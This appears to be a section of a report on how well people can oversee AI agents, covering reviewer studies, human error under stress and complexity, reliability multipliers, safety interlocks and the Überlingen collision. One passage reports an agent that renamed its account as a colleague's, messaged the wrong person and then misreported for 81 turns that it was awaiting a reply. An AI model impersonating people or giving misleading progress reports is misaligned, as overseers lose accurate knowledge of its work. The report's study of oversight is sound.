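Reviewers of AI output can often take as long as they need, so they don't face a queue, but the other problems remain. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people who each used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that the checks did not catch in the other two. Participants could read, test and edit the code, and the instructions warned them that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

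They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. They went beyond the automatic checks to evaluate the code in 65 of the 71 cases, but in about a third of the cases these extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work.

One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's charges but ignored the refunds. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund and noticing that the balance wasn't zero. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases. In five of those, they didn't recognise what the evidence meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

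Programming knowledge appears to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Less skilled participants were not correspondingly less confident, so a company could not identify weaker reviewers by asking how confident they were.

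Participants' success rate rose from 28% to 51% after they saw their results on the first three tasks. They may have learned to test better, or they may have become more willing to judge code defective; one said the results had made them suspect a trap. The success rate for silent defects can't distinguish these explanations, because it doesn't measure how often people "corrected" code that was already right. The tasks were short, the defects were planted, and some participants regarded the stakes as low. Professionals might do better on their own projects, or worse on much larger ones.

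In larger projects, steps depend more on one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Someone who read only the later reports would not know that the agent had renamed its account and asked the wrong person.

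Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs in which several AI agents worked together. The error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run and became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A human reviewer might have used that evidence, but would have had to find it and connect it with a decision made many steps earlier. An AI model did the annotation, so the study doesn't measure how well people can do this. The researchers also left out the hardest runs to review, seven with records of more than 200,000 characters, because neither a person nor a model would read them in one pass.

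Some work also requires knowledge that few people have. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day, and the researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. Several of its answers seemed wrong at first, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answers turned out to be right.

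In this case the graders only had to compare final numbers, not follow the agent's reasoning. They still raised false alarms because some of the reference numbers were wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) likewise found broken evaluations when experts regraded leading physics benchmarks. Rechecking disagreements can correct errors like these, but not errors that the expert and the model share.

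Disagreements between a reviewer and a model also become harder to interpret as tasks grow more complex. Suppose a model is right on 98% of problems and a reviewer on 90%, that their errors are independent, and that they never give the same wrong answer. They will disagree on about 12% of problems, and the model will be wrong in only about 17% of those disagreements. A reviewer who always overruled the model would therefore make the results worse, but one who always deferred to it would be useless as a check.

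### A steady rise or a sudden jump

Conklin and colleagues argue that reviewers cope well with rising complexity up to a point and then lose track, because processing collapses rather than slows when a person has too much to keep in mind. They base this on research on working memory and did not test it themselves, so errors may instead rise gradually with complexity.

Some of the best evidence comes from pilots who read instructions back to air traffic controllers. A longer message should produce more errors even if memory never fails suddenly, because each item is another chance to make one. If every item carries the same independent risk q, the chance of at least one error in n items is

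1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose each error rate that Xing and colleagues give is the share of messages read back incorrectly. The rate for five items then implies that q is about 0.7%, and the formula predicts the rates for longer messages:

| Items in the message | Observed error rate | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 8 | 5% | 5.7% |
| 11 | 11% | 7.7% |
| 15 | 23% | 10.4% |
| 17 | 32% | 11.7% |

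Up to eight items, the additional chances for error explain the whole increase in errors. Beyond eight items, the pilots gradually did worse than predicted. Errors rose more abruptly with the number of topics in a message, from 3.8% with one topic to 8.5% with three and 26% with four. Xing and colleagues connect this with experiments showing that people can reliably combine no more than about four relations at a time. However, the recordings include both normal and emergency flights, so the most complicated messages may also have come at the most stressful moments.

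In one controlled experiment, students chose between options while the experimenters reduced the share of the information that was consistent from 100% to 10%. The error rate rose along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, from almost zero to about 40% with two options and 60% with four, compared with 50% and 75% for pure guessing. On a curve like this, a small increase in complexity adds few errors at either end but many in the middle, so two studies that sampled different parts of it could easily produce conflicting results about whether complexity matters.

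Deadlines can also make a gradual slowdown look like a sudden drop in performance. Bye and colleagues' crews took two thirds longer on average to isolate the generator in the complex version, while the number of crews that failed rose from one to seven. The same performance would have produced three failures with a 30-minute limit and thirteen with a 20-minute limit.

A jump seems most likely when reviewers of AI output stop judging the work itself and rely on a substitute, such as whether the tests pass. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants ran the test cases and then accepted code without understanding all of it. A reviewer who does this will miss every defect the tests miss, however simple or complex the rest of the code is. If defects are rare, the reviewer's overall error rate will still look low, as it did for the reviewer in the first section who approved everything unread.

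The study doesn't show where that point lies. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, but the tasks differed in too many ways to be ranked by complexity. The researchers didn't notice this gap when they piloted the tasks, so even people who know where a defect is may not foresee how hard it will be to find. A company that plans to send its hardest cases to people would need to find that point itself, for example by planting defects in work of increasing complexity and recording how many its reviewers catch.

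## Stress, and several pressures at once

Complex work often comes with other pressures, such as a deadline or the fear of an accident. Engineers usually rate each pressure separately and then combine the ratings, so their estimates depend on both the size of each effect and the rule for combining the ratings.

A stressor is a condition outside the person, such as a deadline, loud noise, heat or danger. In a stress response, the person's heart speeds up, their body releases adrenaline and cortisol, and they may feel anxious. Either can occur without the other. A veteran may stay calm during an alarm that frightens a trainee, and a supervisor may be anxious about a family illness when nothing is wrong at work. A stressor can also cause errors without a stress response, as when noise drowns out an instruction.

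Xing and colleagues define time pressure as the urgency a person perceives, which may not match the actual situation. People can feel rushed when they have plenty of time, for instance because their training rewarded fast decisions. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022), the manual for one of the agency's methods of estimating error probabilities, therefore lists this feeling as one cause of mistakes and treats the chance of running out of time separately.

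### The Yerkes-Dodson law

Many textbooks teach that moderate stress improves performance. According to their version of the Yerkes-Dodson law, performance rises with arousal (roughly, how alert or agitated a person is), peaks at a medium level and then falls, with the peak coming at lower arousal for harder tasks. If this held for supervisors, an employer might improve supervision during a dull watch by making the watch slightly more stressful.

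In 1908, the psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson ran a much narrower test, in which they trained mice to enter a white box instead of a black one by giving them an electric shock when they chose the black one. They counted the trials each mouse needed to learn this, varying the strength of the shock and changing the lighting to make the boxes easier or harder to tell apart. In the easiest version, stronger shocks produced faster learning. In the two harder versions, the mice learned fastest with an intermediate shock, and the best shock was weaker in the harder of the two. Each group contained only a few mice.

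Yerkes and Dodson studied how the strength of an electric shock affected how fast mice learned a task, not how well they performed one they already knew. Later psychologists replaced shock strength with arousal, which Yerkes and Dodson had not measured, and learning speed with performance. The resulting law, that performance peaks at a moderate level of arousal, is difficult to test because almost any result fits it unless someone measures arousal independently. A researcher can explain an improvement under pressure by assuming people were below the peak, and a decline by assuming they were above it.

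Some of the findings Xing and colleagues collected are consistent with the law. Time pressure reduced errors by 10% to 20% in some practised physical tasks but increased errors of understanding. A review by Broadbent found that noise and lack of sleep partly cancel each other's effects, as they might if noise rouses a sleepy person. However, comparing performance with and without a stressor can't reveal a peak, because detecting one takes at least three levels of stress. These results give some reason to think a drowsy supervisor would benefit from stimulation, but they don't establish that a medium level of stress is best for supervision in general.

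### Time pressure, noise and heat

In experiments, acute stress has fairly small effects on average. *The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined 51 studies. In many of them, participants had to give a speech to unfriendly judges or hold a hand in ice water. Stress reduced working memory by about 0.2 standard deviations and the ability to switch between rules or tasks by about 0.3. It also made people worse at ignoring distracting information but slightly better at holding back a response.

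Xing and colleagues include two larger meta-analyses, one of time pressure (125 studies) and one of noise (242 studies). The figures below are changes in accuracy, measured in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean lower accuracy.

| Type of task | Time pressure | Noise other than speech |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | −0.33 | −0.20 |
| Thinking and deciding | −0.66 | −0.21 |
| Physical action | About 0 | −0.49 |
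| Communicating | Not given | −0.43 |

Time pressure does the most harm to thinking, and approving an AI agent's actions is mostly thinking. Speech is also worse for thinking than other noise, with an effect of −0.84. In one experiment, people got 27% of mental arithmetic problems wrong in silence, 30% with traffic noise and 40% with irrelevant speech. A reviewer may therefore make more mistakes when a colleague is on the phone than when there is traffic outside.

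Standard deviations can't be converted into error rates without the original data, so Xing and colleagues also collected studies that counted errors. Under time pressure or stress, detection errors rose by a factor of 1.2 to 2 and errors of understanding by 1.5 to 7. The draft gives the same range for decision errors as for understanding, but its sentence about decisions refers to understanding, so this may be a copying mistake. People under stress also tended to stop collecting information too early and to consider fewer alternatives. A reviewer who does this might accept the first plausible explanation of an odd command.

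Heat affects attention more than reasoning. In a meta-analysis of 22 studies, performance on attention tasks was 14% worse above 80°F (27°C), while performance on reasoning, learning and memory tasks was slightly better. Cold had the opposite pattern, with performance on reasoning, learning and memory tasks 28% worse below 65°F (18°C). In a separate experiment, people tried to divide their attention equally between two visual tasks. As the temperature rose from 25°C to 35°C, their error rates rose from 30% to 65% on one task and from 23% to 40% on the other. They did worse on the task further from the centre of their vision, which suggests that heat had narrowed their attention.

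These studies provide little evidence about professionals in an emergency. The main databases of reactor simulator runs don't record time pressure or stress. In the German maintenance records, staff forgot a step of a rarely performed task once in 48 attempts without stress and twice in 41 attempts under moderately high stress. The error rate was more than twice as high under stress, but the counts differ by only one error.

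### Staged emergencies

Researchers can seldom make people fear for their lives, but Mitchell Berkun and colleagues did so in experiments for the US Army, published in 1962 as *Experimental Studies of Psychological Stress in Man*. They staged emergencies that the soldiers taking part believed were real.

In one experiment, a military aircraft carrying recruits appeared to develop a serious fault. The crew told the recruits to prepare for a crash landing in the sea and gave them forms to complete. One form asked what should happen to their belongings if they died, and another tested their memory of the emergency instructions. The recruits made more mistakes than others who completed the forms without an emergency. In another experiment, a soldier alone at an outpost heard explosions that seemed to come from misdirected artillery. His radio had stopped transmitting, and he had to repair it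 to call for help.

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann used this research in their 1983 handbook for the NRC, which describes the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). They considered it alongside records of real emergencies on air force bombers, in which experienced crews made critical errors roughly 15% of the time. In the staged shelling, by their account, as many as a third of the recruits fled instead of doing the task that would have stopped it. THERP's error probability for diagnosing a fault under extreme stress is 0.25, between these two figures.

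Neither figure measures how often reactor operators misdiagnose a fault. Running away is a different failure from misreading an instrument, and a recruit lacks the crew, procedures and years of training that an operator can rely on. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) reports that the handbook acknowledges that performance under extreme stress varies widely and that data are scarce, partly because such experiments are hard to justify ethically. The 0.25 is best understood as expert judgement informed by a few frightening situations.

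Xing and colleagues compare how long reactor crews took to isolate a steam generator with a ruptured tube in real emergencies and in simulators. The average was 18.5 minutes in six actual accidents with large leaks, while the averages in four sets of simulator runs ranged from 13.8 to 19.8 minutes. Crews were therefore not dramatically slower in the real emergencies. But this is a rough check, because it covers times rather than error rates, and a tube rupture may not make operators fear for their lives as the shelling did.

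### Multipliers for stress and complexity

THERP was laborious to use, so other engineers developed simpler methods from it. One of the best known is SPAR-H, short for Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis, which dates from 1995. An analyst starts with an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis or 0.001 for action, and multiplies it by one number for each of eight factors. Among them are these three:

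| Factor | Level | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | High | 2 |
| Stress | Extreme | 5 |
| Complexity | Moderate | 2 |
| Complexity | High | 5 |
| Available time | Barely adequate | 10 |

The method also gives credit for good conditions. For example, an obvious diagnosis has a complexity multiplier of 0.1.

Boring and Blackman trace SPAR-H's stress multipliers to THERP's values for skilled staff following a procedure step by step. SPAR-H also applies them to diagnosis, which gives an error probability of 0.05 under extreme stress, a fifth of THERP's own figure. The complexity multipliers come from THERP's estimated error probabilities for operators responding to several alarms at once, which are 0.001 for three alarms, 0.002 for four and 0.005 for six. The multiplier for a highly complex task therefore comes from the six-alarm estimate, even when an analyst chooses that rating because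 the evidence is ambiguous.

The method may also double-count stress and complexity. The 1995 version had a single factor for complexity, stress and workload, with a multiplier of 5 for high stress when time was adequate but not plentiful. In 1999, the developers split it into separate factors for available time, stress and complexity. Stress and complexity each kept a maximum multiplier of 5, so a task that is both highly complex and extremely stressful now gets a multiplier of 25. That might be right if stress and complexity cause different errors, but if operators are stressed because the task is complex, the analyst may be counting some of the difficulty twice.

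Multiplying can also produce impossible results. Suppose a diagnosis is highly complex and extremely stressful, and the time is barely adequate. The error probability would be

0.01 × 5 × 5 × 10 = 2.5

The SPAR-H manual, NUREG/CR-6883, therefore has a correction for cases in which three or more factors make performance worse. If P₀ is the starting probability and M is the product of all the multipliers, the corrected probability is

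P = P₀M / [P₀(M − 1) + 1]

In this example P is about 0.72. The formula multiplies the odds of an error (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success) instead of its probability, so the result approaches 1 but never exceeds it.

The correction can produce odd results because it applies only from the third factor onward. A highly complex diagnosis with barely enough time has an estimated error probability of 50%. Adding high stress, which has a multiplier of 2, triggers the correction and raises the estimate only to 50.3%. An analyst who took this literally would conclude that stress hardly matters when a task is already hurried and complex.

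### Adding instead of multiplying

IDHEAS-ECA uses a different rule for 17 of its 20 factors. Each has a weight, and a weight of 5 means five times as many errors as usual, or an excess of 4. The analyst adds up the excesses:

P = P_base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …]

The analyst can then lower the result if the crew is likely to notice and correct the error.

Suppose the base probability is 0.01 and two factors each raise errors fivefold. Multiplying gives

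0.01 × 5 × 5 = 0.25

Adding gives

0.01 × (1 + 4 + 4) = 0.09

The difference grows with each further factor:

| Number of fivefold factors | Multiplying | Multiplying with SPAR-H's correction | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Does not apply | 5% |
| 2 | 25% | Does not apply | 9% |
| 3 | 125% | 56% | 13% |
| 4 | 625% | 86% | 17% |

Adding the effects of several pressures assumes that each one causes the same number of extra errors whatever else is happening, while multiplying them assumes that each one increases errors by the same proportion and so causes more extra errors when errors are already common.

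In IDHEAS-ECA, task complexity, unfamiliarity and poor information help to set the base probability of error, and the other factors multiply that base. For example, when the key evidence is ambiguous, the base probability of misunderstanding the situation is 0.1. Time pressure has a weight of 2 for understanding, which doubles this to 0.2. Emotional stress has a weight of 1.2, which adds another 20% of the base and brings the total to 0.22.

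With high complexity and extreme stress, SPAR-H gives a similar estimate, 0.25. But in SPAR-H, stress accounts for as much of the increase as complexity does, while in IDHEAS-ECA most of the risk comes from the ambiguous evidence. An engineer using SPAR-H might try to reduce the operators' stress, whereas one using IDHEAS-ECA would probably try to improve the instruments.

The 1.2 weight for emotional stress is a placeholder that the NRC uses wherever studies show that a factor harms performance but don't provide enough information to calculate an error rate. For time pressure, the weight is 3 for physical action and only 1.15 for decisions. This is nearly the reverse of the result of the meta-analysis in the earlier draft database, where time pressure did the most harm to thinking and deciding and barely affected physical action. An analyst who applied these weights to someone approving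 an agent's commands could easily underestimate the effect of a deadline.

### Studies of combined pressures

To learn why developers chose one rule over another, Baweja, Coles and colleagues interviewed eight people who had developed or studied these methods. Their Pacific Northwest National Laboratory review, *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (2023), found that most of the methods multiply, largely because THERP did. The developers generally acknowledged that they had no strong mathematical reason for this. Some liked that multiplying gives higher, more cautious estimates. Several were not troubled by probabilities above 1, which they took as a sign that the situation needed fixing.

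Many of them also wanted less emphasis on the numbers. They thought an analysis was most useful for identifying what makes a task hard, and that the numbers were needed mainly for the wider risk assessment. That is a reasonable way to use the methods within a plant, but it gives little support for quoting the numbers as measurements of how fast human performance deteriorates under pressure.

The few papers that compare the rules directly mostly support adding. Liu and Liu examined 31 papers on human performance and found that multiplying typically overestimated the combined effect, while adding came close to it. Xing and colleagues, who identified more than 200 papers that varied several factors, reached a similar conclusion for most of the data they reviewed. When the individual effects were large, the combined effect tended to be smaller than their sum.

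But many of the studies behind this conclusion concern other kinds of factors. One meta-analysis found that ability and motivation have mostly additive effects on job performance. Another review found that heat and noise did not interact much at the levels common in industry, though it described the data as sparse and the methods as often weak. These results help predict the effect of a hot, noisy workshop, but they are much less useful for predicting how a frightened operator will perform with two minutes to interpret conflicting instruments.

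Xing and colleagues also found two kinds of exception. In some studies, one factor mattered only when another was severe. Mental fatigue, for example, had little effect on simple tasks but added errors on complex ones. In others, two demands competed for the same limited resource, such as working memory, and together caused far more errors than the sum of their separate effects. This could easily happen if a second problem appears while a supervisor is already struggling to remember how several steps fit together.

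An experiment by Leon and Revelle illustrates how large the combined effect can be. They gave 120 students geometric puzzles with or without time pressure. The students under pressure believed any puzzle they didn't solve quickly would vanish and count as an error. In fact, only a fifth of the puzzles vanished, and the students had enough time for those.

| Condition | Errors on simple puzzles | Errors on complex puzzles |
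|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| Under time pressure | 4.6% | 37.5% |

Adding the separate effects of pressure and complexity predicts an error rate of about 12% for complex puzzles under pressure. Multiplying them predicts about 32%, which is much closer to the observed 37.5%. This is consistent with IDHEAS-ECA, which would also multiply here because it treats complexity as part of the base error rate. But adding, though generally preferred, can badly underestimate errors for the combination that matters most to a supervisor reviewing difficult work against a deadline.

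All but one of the developers Baweja and colleagues interviewed thought the factors were interdependent, although nearly all the methods treat them as independent. Interdependence can mean that one pressure changes the effect of another, as in Leon and Revelle's experiment. It can also mean that pressures tend to occur together. Complex emergencies, for example, often leave little time. This second kind makes it hard to estimate multipliers from accident records, because one factor seldom varies alone. Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022) examine this problem for SPAR-H in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*.

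Baweja and colleagues suggest that adding suits independent factors and multiplying may suit interdependent ones. But a method that multiplies the chance of error by 5 for stress, regardless of complexity, also treats the two as independent, because stress has the same proportional effect at every level of complexity. Groth's *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors* instead uses factor analysis, a statistical technique, to identify sets of factors that together make errors more likely than their separate effects would suggest. This avoids choosing one rule for every case, but it needs enough records of each combination.

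Adding doesn't always prevent impossible results either. When Baweja and colleagues simulated scenarios with the IDHEAS formula, between about 1% and nearly 50% of them produced an error probability above 1, depending on the type of failure. For example, if more than 20 signals compete for an operator's attention, the base probability of a detection error is 0.3. Rushing so much that the operator stops checking their own work has a weight of 10, which would raise the probability to 3.

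### Predictions compared with real crews

The most direct test of such methods is to compare how often they predict crews will fail with how often crews do fail. The three-phase International HRA Empirical Study made this comparison, and the NRC published the results of the second phase in 2011. About a dozen teams, most using different methods, estimated error probabilities for the fourteen crews in the Halden simulator without seeing how the crews had performed.

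The estimates were only moderately successful. Most teams rated the hardest tasks as riskier than the easiest, but their estimates for the same task often differed by a factor of ten or more. Both the methods and the analysts contributed to these differences, since two people using the same method can describe a situation differently and choose different multipliers.

Many estimates of the failure rate were also far too low for the hardest task, the leaking relief valve that the panel showed as closed. All seven crews failed it, and even with so few crews, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate starts at 59%. Analysts needed to recognise in advance that the crews would have almost no reason to look for the leak; the problem was not that they had added when they should have multiplied.

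With only fourteen crews, the study could not settle which rule is right. Suppose adding predicts a 9% failure rate and multiplying predicts 25%, as in the example above. The chance that exactly two crews would fail is 24% under the first prediction and 18% under the second, so that result would hardly favour either. The rules are even harder to test on easy tasks, because if no crew fails, the true failure rate could still be anything up to about 23%. The simulated accidents also changed several things at once, including the evidence available and the time limit, so they didn't isolate the effect of any one pressure.

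### Measured effects and assumed ones

The best-measured effects are those of ordinary stressors acting alone, and most are modest. In the studies that Xing and colleagues collected, noise raised errors of understanding by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4, while time pressure and stress raised them by a factor of 1.5 to 7. Adding these effects gives a combined factor of 1.6 to 7.4, and multiplying them gives 1.7 to 9.8. For combinations like this, the uncertainty about each effect matters more than the choice between adding and multiplying, so better measurements of time pressure would improve the estimate more than a better formula.

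Whether the two effects multiply matters a great deal when both are large, but the evidence there is thinner. SPAR-H's twenty-five-fold increase for extreme stress and high complexity is the product of two estimates from THERP, and nobody seems to have measured that combination in working reactor crews. A rise of that size is possible, since time pressure and complexity together multiplied errors by 31 in Leon and Revelle's experiment. But the participants were students solving puzzles, and they faced no danger. The widely repeated claim that errors grow multiplicatively with stress and complexity is therefore plausible and supported by some experiments, but not established.

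## Random human error and repeatable machine behaviour

A machine that behaves the same way every time can also repeat a dangerous action every time. This weakens the usual argument for giving safety supervision to machines, which is that people err at random while machines are consistent. That argument is tempting if people fail more often under pressure and nobody can say precisely how much more often.

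### Repeatable, reliable and correct

People often confuse three properties of a safety mechanism:

- It is repeatable if the same input always produces the same response.
- It is reliable if it rarely fails to do what its designers intended.
- It is correct if what they intended is what safety requires.

Suppose a boiler becomes dangerous at 200°C, but an engineer has mistakenly set its automatic cut-off to 250°C. Even if the cut-off trips at exactly that temperature every time, it will trip too late to stop the boiler from bursting. An operator who watches the gauge and shuts the boiler down at 185°C one day and 195°C the next is less repeatable, but acts in time on both days.

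The cut-off's wrong setting is a systematic error, because it recurs whenever the same conditions do. An engineer who tests the cut-off at 220°C will find the error on the first attempt and can correct it permanently, but repeated tests at 260°C will never reveal it. An operator who forgets to check the gauge one day in fifty makes a random error. Enough observation will show how often this happens, but changing a setting will not remove it.

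Machines also fail at random, as when a valve sticks or a sensor breaks, and people make systematic errors too. In *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors*, Gursel, Madadi and colleagues (2024) distinguish slips and lapses, which are unintended, from mistakes, which are errors of judgement. A mistake can recur whenever the same misleading evidence appears, as happened with all seven Halden crews whose panel showed the leaking valve as closed. Gursel and colleagues also separate the active errors of front-line staff from latent conditions, such as a bad staffing policy, which can lie dormant for years and then contribute to errors by one person after another.

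### Interlocks, trips and runtime assurance

An interlock prevents an action until some condition holds. A microwave oven, for example, won't run with its door open. An automatic trip measures something, such as pressure, and shuts the equipment down when the measurement crosses a limit. Software can have interlocks too. If an AI agent has no password for a company's live database, it can't delete the database, even if it tries to and its supervisor is too tired to notice.

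Runtime assurance is for systems too complex to verify, such as a neural network that drives a car. Engineers pair the complex controller with a simple backup they can verify. A monitor checks many times a second whether the backup could still keep the car safe if it took over at the next check. If not, the monitor switches control to the backup immediately. The engineers then have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the neural network.

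The monitor needs a definition of safety that it can calculate. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, describes one for automated driving, in which software may drive however it likes as long as it stays far enough behind the car in front to stop safely, even if that car brakes as hard as physically possible. If both cars travel at speed v, the follower takes time t to react and brakes at rate a, and the leader brakes at a higher rate b, the gap must be at least

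vt + v²/2a − v²/2b

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and braking rates of 6 and 8 metres per second squared, the minimum gap is about 34 metres.

### What a guarantee promises

Manheim notes that if all the cars obey such rules, one can prove that they will never collide. Like other guarantees of this kind, the proof shows that the system never reaches the unsafe state if the assumptions hold. If worn tyres reduce the follower's braking from 6 to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs a gap of about 71 metres, but its software still allows 34, so the proof no longer applies. The rule also assumes that the software has correctly identified whatever is in front, which Uber's car in Tempe failed to do.

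A guarantee is still useful when its assumptions are uncertain. If the assumptions fail on at most one journey in 10,000, and the proof is sound, the car can collide on at most one journey in 10,000. Engineers then have to find out how often the assumptions fail, which is usually easier than predicting everything a neural network might do.

Some automatic mechanisms have no such proof. Manheim's example is the circuit breaker in a financial market, which limits how far prices can move. It can interrupt a crash without a model of its cause, but for the same reason it offers much weaker assurance that the market is safe.

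A proof can allow for human error. In model checking, a program searches every state that a model of a system can reach. Analysts can add possible human errors to the model, such as skipping or repeating a step, and check whether any combination of, for example, two errors leads to danger. If none does, they have a guarantee that doesn't depend on how often people err, though it covers only the kinds of error in the model. If some combination does, the result doesn't show how likely it is. Bolton, Zheng and Kang (2021), in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, therefore added human error probabilities and demonstrated the method on a cash machine. Their method gives the probability of each outcome instead of a yes or no, and its accuracy depends on the accuracy of those error probabilities.

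### How process safety credits trips and operators

Engineers at chemical plants have to decide how much to rely on an automatic shutdown (a trip) and how much on an operator responding to an alarm. IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, grades trips by safety integrity level, which sets a range for how often a trip may fail when needed. Engineers commonly compare safeguards using layer of protection analysis, a simplified risk assessment that assigns a similar figure to the operator's response.

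| Safeguard | Typical credited failure rate when needed |
|---|---|
| Operator's response to an alarm | 1 in 10 |
| Trip, level 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| Trip, level 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Trip, level 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The operator receives this credit only if the alarm is clear, the right response is known in advance and there is enough time to carry it out. The one-in-ten figure is a cautious convention rather than a measured failure rate, and it covers the whole response, from noticing the alarm to completing the action. Actual failure rates can be much lower, or much higher when the instrument readings are misleading.

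A trip's failure rate can be calculated from how often it develops faults and how often it is tested. Suppose a trip develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average, and technicians test it every year. Each fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so the trip is out of action about 0.5% of the time and fails about 1 in 200 times it is needed. If technicians tested it only every four years, it would fail about 1 in 50 times and drop from safety integrity level 2 to level 1. Testing an operator more often does not reduce the operator's error rate as predictably.

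A second trip helps less when some faults affect both trips. If two such trips failed independently, and either could shut the plant down, both would be out of action on about 1 occasion in 30,000. If 10% of faults affect both, perhaps because the same technician miscalibrated them, the figure rises to about 1 in 1,900, and almost all of the remaining risk comes from these shared faults.

These calculations cover random hardware failures, but not errors such as a trip set to the wrong temperature, which fails every time. The standard addresses such errors through requirements for design, review and testing, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 depends on people having done that work well.

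### Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided at about 35,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both planes carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates when they will come closest. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, at that altitude TCAS warns the crew about 48 seconds before the closest approach and issues an instruction at about 35 seconds. The two planes' systems coordinate their instructions so that one plane climbs while the other descends.

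An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both planes. He instructed the Tupolev to descend seven seconds before TCAS instructed it to climb.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction |
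| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The planes collide |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS instruction to descend, so both planes descended.

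Either instruction alone would have prevented the collision. The German accident investigator's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) cites simulations showing that the planes would have passed safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS. It also concludes that the controller's order, though late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. TCAS was repeatable and followed its design, but it was only partly automatic, and its protection depended on the pilots flying the manoeuvre.

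The training and manuals didn't support that assumption. The Tupolev's operations manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool for avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional one. The Boeing's operator based its training on an American circular with clear instructions to follow TCAS. According to the FAA's account, both crews followed their own procedures. The Tupolev crew's decision was therefore at least partly a systematic error that another crew with the same manual could have repeated, although the copilot's objections show that it wasn't inevitable.

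TCAS could also reverse its instructions if a crew did the opposite of what it advised, but only under certain conditions. For example, the planes' heights had to differ already by more than 100 feet in the new direction. Its designers had added these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have undermined pilots' trust. Two planes descending together didn't meet the conditions. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident. According to the simulations, it would have issued a reversal in this case, and the planes would have separated if the Boeing's crew had obeyed.

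The controller's errors also had random and systematic causes. He told the Tupolev's crew that the other plane was at two o'clock when it was at ten o'clock, which may have been a simple slip. But he was also working alone at two radar screens with different scales, because his colleague had gone to rest and he had to guide a delayed Airbus. Managers had tolerated this staffing for years. Technicians had disabled the visual conflict alert, which would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, and had switched off the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their screens and tried to call Zurich eleven times. An audible alert sounded in Zurich 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody heard it.

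In May 2001, the same controller had been involved in another loss of safe separation, again while working alone. BFU saw no reason for general doubt about his competence. In both events, as BFU pointed out, no second controller was there to catch an error, and anyone else in his place would have had the same lack of support.

FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that after the collision, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, insisted that TCAS instructions override everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. The rule makes both crews follow the same source, and only TCAS coordinates its instructions between the planes in the last seconds. This doesn't assume that TCAS always gives better instructions than a controller.

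### The Boeing 737 MAX

At Überlingen, one crew didn't follow a correct instruction from the automatic system, but on the Boeing 737 MAX, the pilots had to stop an automatic function that was doing the wrong thing. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when the plane seemed to be flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, which can cause a stall. Indonesian investigators found that MCAS relied too heavily on a single sensor to measure that angle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

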